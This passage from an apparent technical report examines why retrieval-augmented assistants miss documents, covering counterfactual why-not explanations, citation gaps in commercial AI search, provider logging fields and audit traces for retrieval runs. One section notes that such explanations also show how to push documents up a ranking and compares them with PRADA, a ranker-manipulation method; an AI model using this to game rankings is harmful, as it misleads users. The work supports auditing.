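At equal weights the favourite comes fourth. It enters the results if the traveller asks for four hotels, or if price gets 70% of the weight. To choose between such repairs, the method gives each one a penalty:

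Penalty = λₖ · Δk / (r − k) + λ_w · Δw / √(1 + Σwᵢ²)

Here r is the missing item's original rank, k is the original cutoff, and Δk is the increase in the cutoff. The wᵢ are the original weights, and Δw is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. The two λ values sum to 1 and express which change the user would mind more. With both at 0.5, asking for a fourth hotel has a penalty of 0.5 and reweighting has a penalty of 0.12.

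The search for the cheapest repair has four steps:

1. Go down the original ranking until the missing item appears, which gives r. If it never appears, the item isn't in the database, and that is the answer.
2. Collect sets of weights at which the missing item ties with a competitor. Its rank changes only at ties, so the smallest useful change of weights always lies at one. In the hotel example, the favourite ties with C when price has two-thirds of the weight.
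3. Rank the items again under each set of weights, starting with the sets closest to the original. Abandon a set once the missing item has fallen too far for the repair to beat the best penalty so far.
4. Return the combination of cutoff and weights with the lowest penalty.

With many attributes there are infinitely many ties, so the method samples about 800 sets of weights by default. That gives an 80% chance that at least one set is among the best 0.2%.

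The smallest change to a query that would bring back a missing result can still be a poor explanation of why it was missing. In a test on basketball statistics, a query for the top three centres in NBA history, with equal weight on five statistics, left out Yao Ming. To explain his absence, the method found weights that put him third, with 88% of the total on free-throw percentage. Few people would judge a centre mainly on free throws.

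The method also applies to the QX-417 case, because reciprocal rank fusion is a weighted sum of two reciprocal ranks. The test log enters the read set if the operator raises the cutoff from 10 to 11, or if keyword search gets just over 55.6% of the weight and no other passage overtakes the log. With equal λ values, the penalties are 0.5 for the cutoff and 0.03 for the weights.

An operator might well prefer the repair with the higher penalty, since adding one passage for one question is a smaller change than using new weights for every question. The formula doesn't reflect this because it divides the increase in the cutoff by r − k, so a repair that changes only the cutoff always has a penalty of λₖ, whether it adds one passage or ten thousand.

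### Changing the words

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed the outcome. For a text ranker, that change can be to the cutoff, the query or the document.

In *Answering Why-Not Spatial Keyword Top-k Queries via Keyword Adaption*, Chen, Xu and colleagues applied this approach to map searches, which rank places by distance and shared keywords. In their worked example, a user asks for the single best match, but the expected place ranks third. Under a similar penalty formula, raising the cutoff to three gives a penalty of 0.5, while replacing one of the two keywords puts the place first with a penalty of 0.33.

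A neural ranker has no simple formula to inspect, so the usual way to explain its rankings is to change the document or query and rerun the model. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presented an early tool for doing this. In its demonstration, a search of a news collection for "covid outbreak" ranks a fake news article about microchips in vaccines third out of ten. The tool finds that deleting two sentences would push the article down to eleventh. It tries every single-sentence deletion before any pair, so deleting only one would not have been enough. It also finds that adding "5G" to the query would raise the article to second, and adding "5G microchip" would raise it to first.

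These edits explain why the document appeared in the results, but not why another was left out. CREDENCE comes closer to explaining an omission with another function, which takes a document in the results and finds a similar one that ranked below the cutoff. In the demonstration, it finds a near copy of the fake article that lacks the words "covid" and "outbreak". Their absence probably explains the copy's lower rank.

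Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, look for words that would raise an excluded document's rank if added to it. For each query, they train a simple classifier to imitate the ranker. Its only inputs are the counts of roughly 150 to 180 important words in each document, and it learns to distinguish the top results from a sample of the rest. An optimiser then searches for changes to the excluded document's word counts that would make the classifier place it among the top results. The optimiser favours changes to few words, and the framework keeps only solutions that add words without removing any. They then add these words to the document and run the real ranker again.

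They tested this on three collections, using 100 queries from each and five documents per query from outside the top ten. For comparison, they also tried adding the query words missing from the document, and adding prominent words from the five top-ranked documents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the document's rank improved, for a collection of short web passages and the better of two classifiers.

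| Ranker | Missing query words | Words from the top five | Chandna and Sen's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50 | 42 | 69 |
| ColBERT | 56 | 48 | 75 |
| MonoT5 | 52 | 75 | 82 |
| Splade | 49 | 71 | 80 |

The framework did best here, but it didn't always beat the simple methods. On the TREC Robust collection, copying words from the top five documents matched it for MonoT5 (both 75%) and slightly beat it for Splade (74% against 73%).

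The measure also counts any rise in rank as a success, even a move from 400th to 399th, which would still leave the document too low to reach the model. For MonoT5, the framework added about 13 words on average to passages that average 65, too many to isolate a single word that kept a passage out.

The words can still be informative. For the query "what is a caret?", adding "display", "diamond" and "weight" made MonoT5 rank a passage higher. A caret is a typographical mark, but diamonds are weighed in carats, so the ranker may have treated "caret" as a misspelling of "carat". An operator who saw this would know to check the spelling before changing the document.

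### Three explanations for page six

The engineer's question about page six has at least three correct answers. Keyword search didn't return page six because all 60,000 passages that contain "cold" outscored it. Suppose embedding search ranked it 40th, giving it a fused score of 1/100, or 0.0100, and that this score put it 80th on the candidate list. The winter note took the last place in the read set with a score of 0.0195.

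| Change | Effect on page six |
|---|---|
| Raise the cutoff from 10 to 80 | Takes the last place in the read set |
| Add "QX-417" to the passage | Ranks 13th or better in keyword search and scores at least 1/73 + 1/100 = 0.0237 |
| Ask about "crack in seal at low temperature" | Ranks 25th in keyword search and 4th in embedding search, and scores 1/85 + 1/64 = 0.0274 |

In the second row, only the 12 passages that already contain the part number could outrank page six in keyword search. The calculation assumes that the extra word leaves the embedding rank at 40, but page six would get in even if that rank fell to 111. The ranks in the third row are invented, and a new question also changes every other passage's score. If the tenth passage on the new list scores 0.0210, page six gets in.

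Each explanation is true, because each change would have been enough with everything else left alone. But they lead to very different repairs.

A cutoff of 80 would send the model 64,000 tokens of text for every question, most of it irrelevant. Whoever prepares the index would have to add the part number. The operator could copy each report's title into all of its passages, which would also raise the ranking of every other page that just calls the part "the seal", along with the irrelevant pages of those reports.

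Rewording the question needs no change to the system, but the new wording doesn't mention the QX-417 and will also retrieve documents about cracks in other seals. It comes most naturally to someone who already knows that a seal cracked, whereas the employee was asking whether one had ever failed.

The second explanation is probably the most useful to this operator, because it points to a fault that affects many passages and that they can fix once. But that is a judgement about repairs, and nothing in the ranking calculation makes the missing part number the real cause and the cutoff a secondary one.

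### Retrieved but not used

Adding page six to the read set might still not change the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti et al., 2026) presents RAG-E, a framework that explains the retriever and the generator (the language model that writes the answer) separately.

For the retriever, RAG-E starts with a version of the text with every word replaced by a placeholder. It moves to the real text in 100 small steps and adds up each word's effect on the similarity score. For the generator, it holds the original answer fixed, reruns the model with different subsets of the retrieved passages, and estimates how much each passage contributed to each word of the answer. Ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so it samples 100 of them.

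Randl and colleagues applied this to two retrievers and three language models on three sets of questions, with ten passages in each prompt. On 16% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the models and questions, the retriever's top passage was not among the three that most influenced the answer. On 15% to 83% of queries, the most influential passage came from outside the retriever's top three.

If rank and influence were unrelated, the top passage would fall outside the three most influential about 70% of the time. So in the worst combinations, the retriever's first choice was no more likely to be among those three than a passage picked at random from the ten. In the best ones, rank and influence agreed fairly well. The passages averaged only 50 to 90 words, and Randl and colleagues note that systems with hybrid search or a reranker need further testing. The QX-417 assistant uses hybrid search.

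A counterfactual explanation can show the engineer why page six was not retrieved, but RAG-E's generator analysis covers only passages that were. The operator can check whether the generator would have used page six by adding it to the prompt by hand and asking the question again. If the answer still doesn't mention the crack, better retrieval won't help.

### Knowing which document to ask about

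With all these methods, someone has to name the missing document. This is easy in *YASK*, a 2016 demonstration by Chen, Xu and colleagues that answers why-not questions about 539 hotels in Hong Kong. Its map marks every hotel, including those that missed the cutoff, and the user clicks on one to ask about it. The employee has no such map of the 1,000,000 permitted passages, and the engineer can ask about page six only from having written it.

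The method therefore suits people who already have the document, such as its author, a supplier whose product never comes up, or an investigator with a copy from elsewhere. An ordinary user usually asks the assistant because they don't know what the files contain. At most, they may notice one omission and start to wonder about others, a reaction Chen and colleagues describe in users who notice that a place they know is missing. Explaining the first omission doesn't show whether there are more.

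Some methods require the questioner to know less. The definition in *To not miss the forest for the trees* allows a partial description with blanks, so the engineer could ask about any QX-417 test from 2019. *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies* (2014) explains one missing item by identifying a whole class of missing items. In its example, a publication is missing from the results, along with every other Springer publication. Similarly, asking about one cold-chamber spreadsheet could reveal that the assistant can't retrieve any spreadsheet. CREDENCE's search for similar documents can find an excluded document that nobody named. But each of these methods starts from something the questioner knows or has been shown, and none would lead the employee from a plausible answer to twelve relevant passages that never reached the candidate list.

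### Explanations as instructions for ranking higher

Explaining what would have brought a document into the results also shows people how to get it included. Chen and colleagues present this as a benefit. For example, they describe the owner of a Sichuan restaurant in Shanghai who wants to know which keywords would put it in the top ten for searches near a famous tower. The same advice would help someone promoting a bad restaurant or a false story.

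Chandna and Sen argue that their purpose differs from an attacker's, because they look for information the document lacked, while an attacker tries to deceive the ranker with small substitutions. Their framework nevertheless raised the document's rank about as often as PRADA, a method designed to manipulate neural rankers. Under MonoT5, the document rose in 82% of cases with their framework and 80% with PRADA. Under ColBERT, the figures were 75% and 74%.

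PRADA treats the ranker as a black box, so withholding explanations wouldn't stop a determined manipulator who can run many searches, though it would make casual manipulation harder. The risk also depends on who writes the documents. Publishers on the open web compete for attention, and many would use the explanations to manipulate rankings. The manufacturer's employees have less reason to do so, and the operator can see who changed a file.

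The ranker can't distinguish an honest edit from a misleading one. Page six has a passage about the QX-417, so adding the part number there would make the passage clearer. But the same edit would raise the winter maintenance note's keyword score by about as much as it would raise page six's, although the note contains nothing about that part.

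## What users and developers are shown: cited, read and candidate documents

A user who doesn't know of a specific missing document depends on the lists the system provides. The system could list the passages the answer cites, the passages the model read, or the candidates from which the system chose those passages. The table shows what each list would reveal in the running example.

| Level of disclosure | Passages listed | Relevant passages among them (of 40) | What a passage's absence establishes |
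|---|---|---|---|
| Cited set | 4 | 4 at most | The answer doesn't credit it |
| Read set | 10 | 8 | The system excluded it at some stage |
| Candidate list | 1,000 | 28 | The system excluded it before the final cut, or never indexed it |

The read set would show whether the model saw the test log, which the citations can't. The candidate list would also show the log's rank, so that someone could compare the log with the passages ranked above it. Only the candidate list would let the employee discover omissions they didn't already know about. By reading through the 990 near misses, they would find twenty relevant passages that nobody had named. The twelve relevant passages that never became candidates wouldn't appear in any of the three.

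For web search, the lists are usually less precise because they contain page addresses rather than passages. A page can be listed as read even if the model received only part of it, without the relevant paragraph.

### The attribution gap in spring 2025

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured the gap between the documents that commercial products read and the documents they cited. They used about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a site where two models answer the same question side by side. The answers came from eleven models with web search, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar families.

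The attribution gap for an answer is the number of different web pages in the model's search log minus the number of different pages the answer cites. The count of cited pages excludes citations that led nowhere or to a page missing from the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap (median) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
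| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Perplexity's models typically logged ten pages and cited half of them. The study's abstract gives the number cited as three to four, but the median in its table is five. Some of the difference between model families comes from how much they search. For a typical current-affairs question with five logged pages, the study's statistical model predicts about three uncited pages for Perplexity's Sonar and for Gemini, and 0.2 for GPT-4o.

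GPT-4o seems to cite nearly everything it reads, but Strauss and colleagues think OpenAI trimmed the logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in its log, although a model can't normally cite a page it hasn't retrieved. In limited testing, OpenAI's own app also showed far more website visits than the logs did. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have recalled some of the unlogged addresses from training, but the two discrepancies together make trimming likely. A weakness of the measure is that a provider can bring its attribution gap to zero either by citing more pages or by logging fewer.

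Gemini's 92% needs similar caution, because it may partly reflect where the citations were stored. Strauss and colleagues counted links and numbered references in the text of the answer, but Google's developer interface returns the links between sentences and sources separately. In a sample response from May 2025, reproduced in Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, Gemini 2.0 Flash gives a weather forecast for Chicago with no links in the text, and a separate block of data connects two of its sentences to web pages. By the study's count, that answer has no citations. Users could still miss the sources, because they would see them only if the application's developer had added them to the page.

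The study also had to assume that the model had read every page in its log and that each page was relevant. Some of the uncited pages may have contributed nothing to the answer, in which case it was reasonable not to cite them.

Because two models had answered each question, Strauss and colleagues could also estimate how many more citations a model gives for each additional page in its log. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and Perplexity's own models covered nearly that whole range. The share of read pages that a product cites therefore seems to depend more on how a company configures the product than on which company makes it.

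### What has changed, and what the apps show

All the models in that study are now several generations old, and answers without citations have become much less common. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Only a small share of the 2,848 responses had no citations, and the products averaged between 7.3 and 14.7 sources per response. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the LMArena questions covered everything from software to creative writing, where people may expect fewer sources. Even so, the product that cited no sources in 92% of its answers in the earlier study has clearly changed, since it now averages at least seven.

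A longer list of citations still shows users only the cited documents, and even those may not support the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search at length and then write a report. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and the leading models' links went to relevant pages more than 80% of the time. But the cited page could fail to support the specific claim nearly half the time. A user who checks only that the links open and look relevant would miss most of these failures.

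Users of a consumer app often can't access the data that developers receive, so the app's display is their only evidence. The extra visits in OpenAI's app suggest that the display isn't necessarily less complete than the developer data, but these users can't compare the two. If an app lists fifteen pages, they can't tell whether it read fifteen or sixty. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating displayed citations as a complete retrieval trace, meaning a stored record of everything from the query to the read set.

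A user also cannot recover the missing pages by asking again. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a study in which Grossman and colleagues compared the sources in ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini for 11,500 queries. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both, and the average was below 0.2. Two lists of ten pages with three in common score 3/17, or about 0.18, so an ordinary Google search would show most users largely different pages from those behind the AI answer. The sources also varied when the researchers repeated a query.

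### What developers can request

Developers who build on a provider's search tool receive structured data along with the answer. The table compares three providers' current web search documentation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Cited pages | Address, title, position in the answer | Address, title, up to 150 characters of the cited text | Address, title, site, and the part of the answer each page supports |
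| Other pages retrieved | Addresses, on request | Address, title and date of last update | No separate list |
| Full text given to the model | No field described | Encrypted | Not for web pages |
| Rank or relevance score | No field described | No field described | No field described |
| Results the search engine ranked lower | No field described | No field described | No field described |

OpenAI offers what it calls the complete list of URLs the model consulted. Developers must request it, and it is available only in the Responses API, the newer of the company's two main developer interfaces. Applications that use the older one receive only the citations.

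It isn't entirely clear whether this list shows candidate documents or only those the model read. OpenAI also describes it as all the addresses retrieved during a search. Its reasoning models can search first and then open individual pages separately, so a page could be retrieved without being opened. The list is closer to a candidate list if it includes unopened pages; otherwise, it is a read set at the level of pages. A separate setting caps how much text the search may return, so the model may not have read every listed page in full.

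Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a response that lists every result the search returned, whether or not the answer cites it. The text of each page is encrypted. To continue the conversation, the developer sends the encrypted text back unchanged, and Anthropic decrypts it for the model to use again. A developer who saves the response therefore has page text that only Anthropic can decrypt. They could ask the model what a page contained, but they would be relying on the model's account of its own sources.

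Google calls the process grounding, and its response comes closest to listing only cited sources. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* defines each listed source as evidence that supports a claim the model made, which leaves no obvious place for a page the model read but didn't use. When operators search their own files, the response also includes the text of each source. Google used to give a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how well a source supported a sentence, but that field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later. Citations are harder to check without the score, but the ranking is no more hidden than before, because the score never measured rank.

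The documentation for the three tools describes no way to get results that the underlying search engine ranked below the ones it returned. A developer could try to reach some of them by blocking the sites that came up the first time and searching again, which all three tools allow. This method would be rough, because the model writes the search query and may write a different one the second time.

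The same controls can exclude sites without users seeing it. OpenAI lets a developer limit a search to as many as 100 sites or block as many. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrator, as well as the developer, restrict which sites the tool searches, so even the developer may not know why a site never appears.

The developer then decides what the user sees, within the provider's display rules. All three companies require applications to show citations or supporting sources. Google also requires a button that opens the ordinary Google results for the model's search query. Users can look for other sources there, but given the low overlap that Grossman and colleagues found, the results don't show them the candidates. None of the three companies requires an application to show the rest of the read set. Strauss and colleagues recommend a common format in which every provider would report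 each retrieval step. The next section covers what such records need to contain.

### When the model writes the filter

In February 2026, Anthropic added dynamic filtering to its search tool, a new stage at which a web page can be dropped before the model reads it. Until then, everything the tool returned went straight to the model. With dynamic filtering, the model writes a short program that runs the search, receives the results and picks out parts of them. Only the program's output reaches the model's context, the text it can draw on when it answers.

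Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests on two sets of questions. The answer to each BrowseComp question is one fact that is deliberately hard to find online. DeepsearchQA questions have many correct answers, and a response is expected to include all of them.

| Test and measure | Model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
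| BrowseComp, accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The gains average 11 percentage points, and the models used 24% fewer input tokens. Improvements this large make sense if irrelevant text distracts a model. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the gains may be different today.

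The DeepsearchQA result seems to show that filtering doesn't throw away what the model needs, but it can't quite establish that. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall R, here the share of the correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Sonnet 4.6's F1 rose from 52.6% to 59.4%, but F1 can rise even when a model finds fewer of the correct answers. In a hypothetical case, the same increase would result if precision rose from 50% to 75% while recall fell from 55.5% to 49.2%. Sonnet 4.6's recall may well have risen too, but someone worried about exclusion would want to see it reported separately.

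In an ordinary search, the model receives every result in the list Anthropic gives developers, so that list is the read set. When a program filters the results first, the list is only a candidate list, and the read set is whatever the program passes to the model. Measuring the attribution gap from a candidate list would count pages as read that the model never saw.

By default, the developer can therefore see the titles and dates of all pages that went into the filter, including any that it discarded entirely. None of the three providers comes closer to disclosing near misses. But the page text remains encrypted, so the developer can't read what the program removed. They may also be unable to read the program. The response includes blocks with the program's results, and each search has a label identifying the run it came from, but Anthropic doesn't state in its web search documentation that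 the code is included.

In the newest version of the tool, the developer can also remove the filtered searches and their results from the response by setting `response_inclusion` to `excluded`. Anthropic offers this setting for automated work that doesn't need the raw results. It doesn't reduce token use, because the model reads only the program's output either way. A developer who chooses it has no list of what the filter received, and repeating the search later may return different pages. Another setting turns filtering off, so every result goes to the model.

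### Is a rule written as code easier to inspect?

A person can at least read a program, unlike the learned scores discussed earlier. Suppose the employee asks a web-connected assistant about the QX-417, and the model writes a filter that keeps a paragraph only if it contains the part number and at least one of the words "cold", "frost" and "freezing". The filter would discard a paragraph on a customer's maintenance blog that reads "Our QX-417 cracked at minus thirty."

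Anyone with the code and the sentence can see that the sentence contains none of the three words on the filter's list, and that the filter would have kept it if the list had included "minus". An auditor could also run the filter over a thousand other paragraphs and count the relevant ones it drops. If an embedding model had dropped the sentence, even repeated experiments would only suggest a reason.

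The objection is that the filter still depends on a learned criterion. A language model chose the three words, and its weights don't show why it left out "minus" or "temperature". A code comment giving a reason would be generated text, with the same weakness as a language model's stated reasons for a ranking. The filter also works only on pages that a search engine has already selected, probably with learned scores of its own. The model writes a new program for the next question, so a flaw in this one may never recur.

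This last difficulty is smaller than it looks because programs are text. An operator who kept ten thousand of them could search for patterns, such as how often the filters require an exact part number or drop pages older than a year. Finding such patterns in ten thousand similarity scores would be much harder.

The rule is easier to inspect than a learned score, provided that someone keeps both the code and the text it ran on. The code alone shows what kind of text the filter would discard, but not which passages it actually discarded. A rule can also be easy to read and still work badly. The three-word filter could not match "cracked at minus thirty" with a question about cold weather, though an embedding model might well have.

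### FastSearch, a ranking that came out in court

The search engine behind the tool applies its own criteria first, and providers rarely describe them. Some details of Google's system became public through a lawsuit. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled on remedies in the government's case against Google's search monopoly. The court found that Google grounds Gemini with a proprietary technology called FastSearch, which produces a shortened ranked list of web results. FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality.

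The name FastSearch was new even to people who study Google's rankings professionally. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search* credits Marie Haynes, a search marketer, with spotting it in the ruling.

The court also described part of the criterion. FastSearch relies mainly on RankEmbed, a deep-learning model that matches queries to documents by their embeddings and can find good results even when the query lacks certain terms. Google trained it on search logs and scores from human raters. The public version of the ruling gives the period of the logs, 70 days, but omits the percentage of them that Google used.

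The litigation revealed details Google had withheld, but the model that selects pages for Gemini learned its criterion, so there was no stated rule to disclose. Outsiders now know what kind of model it is and what kind of data shaped it, but not which pages it tends to miss. The ruling also doesn't list the ordinary ranking signals that FastSearch leaves out. One practitioner outside Google, quoted by Search Engine Journal, guessed that it skips many of the spam and quality signals, which would explain why some penalised sites appeared in early AI Overviews. If so, Gemini may read pages that ordinary search would rank low, in place of better ones.

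According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, developers who ground answers through Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service, receive information from the ranked FastSearch results but not the results themselves. Google limits this access to protect its intellectual property.

The court refused the government's request to make Google share FastSearch results with competitors. Its reasons concerned competition in search, not whether anyone could check Gemini's sources. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have appealed in the case.

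The court granted qualified competitors a one-time copy of some data about Google's web index, including each page's address, when Google first saw it, when Google last crawled it, and its spam score. With that copy, a company could check whether a page was available to Google's search on the day of the snapshot, which even a full candidate list would not show. But the data goes to rival search companies, not to Gemini's users or the people who wrote the pages.

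## The records needed to reconstruct a retrieval run

An operator that runs its own search doesn't have to rely on what a provider discloses. The manufacturer could save a record of every search its assistant makes, and an investigator could use it months later to find out whether the test log was ever a candidate. For this to work, the record must include the passages the search rejected. People usually design such records to fix faults or to trace an answer back to its sources, and neither purpose requires much detail about rejected passages.

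### Logs, provenance and replay

A log records what happened and when, for example that at 10:14 on 3 March the assistant searched for the employee's question, received 1,000 candidates and passed ten to the model. Provenance records where each passage came from, such as its source report, page and upload date. Replay means rerunning the search on saved copies of the index and models to see whether it returns the same ten passages.

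Writers in this area use the terms loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines retrieval provenance as the retrieved chunks, their source documents and similarity scores, and the access filter in force. Under the definitions above, some of these items belong in a log. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) separates claim provenance, which links a statement to its evidence, from execution provenance, which records actions and tool calls.

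Claim provenance is little use for finding exclusions because it traces the answer back to its sources and never reaches a passage that contributed nothing. The manufacturer could have perfect provenance for all ten passages the model read, and the test log would not appear in it. Execution provenance can include the test log if the operator treats all 1,000 candidates as inputs to the final cut. In PROV, a web standard for provenance, each candidate would be an entity, the cut would be an activity, and the software that made the cut would be an agent.

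Neither kind of record would include the twelve relevant passages that never became candidates. To investigate those, an auditor needs the saved index and can use it to score any passage, including one nobody considered at the time.

### What an audit of exclusion needs

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original question, every rewritten query, and the query's embedding | What did the system search for? |
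| Time and index snapshot | Was the document in the index at that moment, and in which version? |
| Permissions and filters, including any filter code a model wrote | Did a rule remove the document before scoring? |
| Versions of the embedding model, reranker and language model | Which learned criteria applied? |
| Search settings, fusion rule and cutoff | Would other settings have let the document in? |
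| Identifier of every candidate, with its rank or score at each stage | How close did the document come, and which stage hurt it? |
| Stage and reason for each rejection | What would someone have to fix? |
| Exact text placed in the prompt, in order | Did the model receive the whole passage or a shortened one? |
| Answer and citations | Which passages does the answer credit? |

Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list similar records for a different problem. They study a filter that removes or labels web pages whose publishers have a stake in the question, such as a vendor's comparison of its own product with a rival's. They argue that researchers must run every version of the filter on the same archived candidates to measure its effect on answers. If researchers search again for each version, ranks may shift and pages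 may vanish, and nobody can separate those changes from the filter's effect. Zhou and colleagues would therefore keep the candidate order, the excluded pages and each page's original rank.

Saving the exact prompt sent to each system can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial RAG products, including one from CustomGPT.ai, where they work. They meant to tell every product to decline questions that its documents couldn't answer. After the test, they found from their logs that CustomGPT.ai's product had never received that instruction, because it doesn't accept one with each request. Without the logs, they would have reported that all three products received the same instruction.

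A rejection reason may be incomplete because it usually names only the first test that a passage failed. The test log, ranked eleventh, was rejected at the cutoff. But if each passage had 800 tokens and the prompt had room for 8,000, the test log would have failed the token limit too, and raising the cutoff would have changed nothing. An operator can record the result of every test for every candidate, though this takes some extra storage and computation.

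### A trace for the QX-417 question

A retrieval trace with these fields might begin as follows. The times and version names are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Original question | Has the QX-417 seal ever failed in cold weather? |
| Keyword query | QX-417, seal, cold |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 |
| Index snapshot | 3 March, 02:00; 1,200,000 passages |
| Permission filter | Applied before the search; 1,000,000 passages left |
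| Other filters | None |
| Keyword search | BM25, k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 |
| Embedding search | Model version 4; HNSW graph saved with the snapshot |
| Fusion | Reciprocal rank fusion, constant 60 |
| Reranker | None |
| Cutoff | Top 10 |
| Prompt | Ten passages, all whole, with the text of each |
| Citations | Four passages |

Below it would come 1,000 rows, one for each candidate. Three of them matter here.

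| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score | Final rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter maintenance note | 40 | 45 | 0.0195 | 10 | Read, not cited |
| Test log | 3 | 400 | 0.0180 | 11 | Rejected at the cutoff, 0.0015 short |
| Test report, page six | None | 40 | 0.0100 | 80 | Rejected at the cutoff |

The engineer can now see that keyword search contributed nothing to page six's score, which points to the missing part number. Unlike fused scores alone, the two rank columns also let anyone use a calculator to try a different fusion rule, such as one with a constant of 40 instead of 60.

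If the document in question has no row, the investigator can still find out why, in three steps:

1. Look for it in the snapshot. If it isn't there, the system never indexed it, as with the cold-chamber spreadsheet.
2. Check it against the permissions and filters.
3. Compute its exact keyword and embedding scores and compare them with the lowest scores that made each list. If its embedding score would have earned a place, the approximate search missed it. If both scores fall short, the system ranked it too low.

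All three steps need the snapshot, and the last one also needs the query's embedding.

### What existing formats record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the names and formats of the records software produces as it runs, so one monitoring tool can read data from many products. It calls the record of a single operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for retrieval, with fields for the data source, the model, the number of results requested, the query text and the documents retrieved. Each document should carry at least an identifier and a relevance score.

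OpenTelemetry makes the query text, documents, prompt and answer opt-in, so software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. Its reasons include storage cost and the sensitivity of the content. It advises operators with large or sensitive volumes to store the content elsewhere and keep only a reference in the span. An operator who accepts the defaults will have a record that a search took place, but not the query or the results.

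Even with everything turned on, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of these fields, has none for rejected candidates, reasons for rejection, filters or the index version. OpenTelemetry has since moved the definitions to a separate repository and still classes them as in development, so fields may be added. In the meantime, an operator can recover some of this information by recording a separate span for each stage. If the retriever's span lists 1,000 documents and the span for the final cut lists ten, comparing them identifies the 990 rejected candidates.

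The large providers' records have about the same limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, drawing on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One mechanism is retrieval and citation logging, which Ansari defines as recording the documents retrieved, the content passed to the model and the citations in the answer. The survey gives it the highest readiness rating because all four companies offer it. However, a log can meet this definition without listing any documents the system considered but did not retrieve.

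*Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (Khurshid and Sehgal, 2026) presents a research system that records a trace with a row for every candidate. The system handles construction quotes and contracts, and searches about 1,000 spreadsheet rows and other passages per job. It scores each candidate by counting query words, adding or subtracting points for its section, and penalising length. The candidate must then fit the overall token budget and its section's share, and must not repeat too much of what the system has already chosen. Each row of the trace stores the parts of the score, the result at each stage, the final decision and the reason for it.

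Their published sample for the query "scope of work" includes these four candidates:

| Section | Query words found | Section points | Overlap with chosen text | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of Works | 1 | 6.5 | 0.00 | Selected |
| Below Grade | 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | Selected |
| Scope of Works | 0 | 6.0 | 0.78 | Rejected as redundant |
| Terms & Conditions | 3 | −2.5 | 0.42 | Rejected for its penalty |

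The passage from the terms and conditions matched more query words than any other but lost because a rule marks down its section. Someone who thinks that rule is wrong for contract questions can see it here and object to it. Across the case study, redundancy accounted for 46% of rejections, the token budget for 28%, the section budget for 17% and low relevance for 9%, so a log of relevance scores alone would have left most rejections unexplained.

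The trace is this readable because people wrote the scoring rule. With a learned reranker, the same columns would hold a number whose criterion nobody can state. Khurshid and Sehgal's trace format also has no field for the run, the query or the index version. The first passage in the table has an overlap of 0.00, but an appendix lists the same passage with 0.20. The two rows may come from different runs, but readers can't tell from the rows.

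| Field | OpenTelemetry | Khurshid and Sehgal's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Opt-in | No field |
| Index version | No field | No field |
| Permissions and filters | No field | No field |
| Passages returned | Opt-in, with score | Yes, with each part of the score |
| Candidates rejected | No field | Yes, with stage and reason |
| Text the model read | Opt-in, as part of the prompt | No field |

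### Checking a trace automatically

Once an operator has traces, software can check them in bulk. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, present AuditKIT, a library with seven checks that compare a trace with a versioned snapshot of the documents. None of them uses a language model as a judge. They test whether:

- the system retrieved a complete set of the evidence needed
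- that evidence was still there in the final prompt
- the documents were current on the date of the decision
- the user had the right to see them
- the cited text exists and supports the answer
- the numbers are right
- the system declined to answer exactly when it should have.

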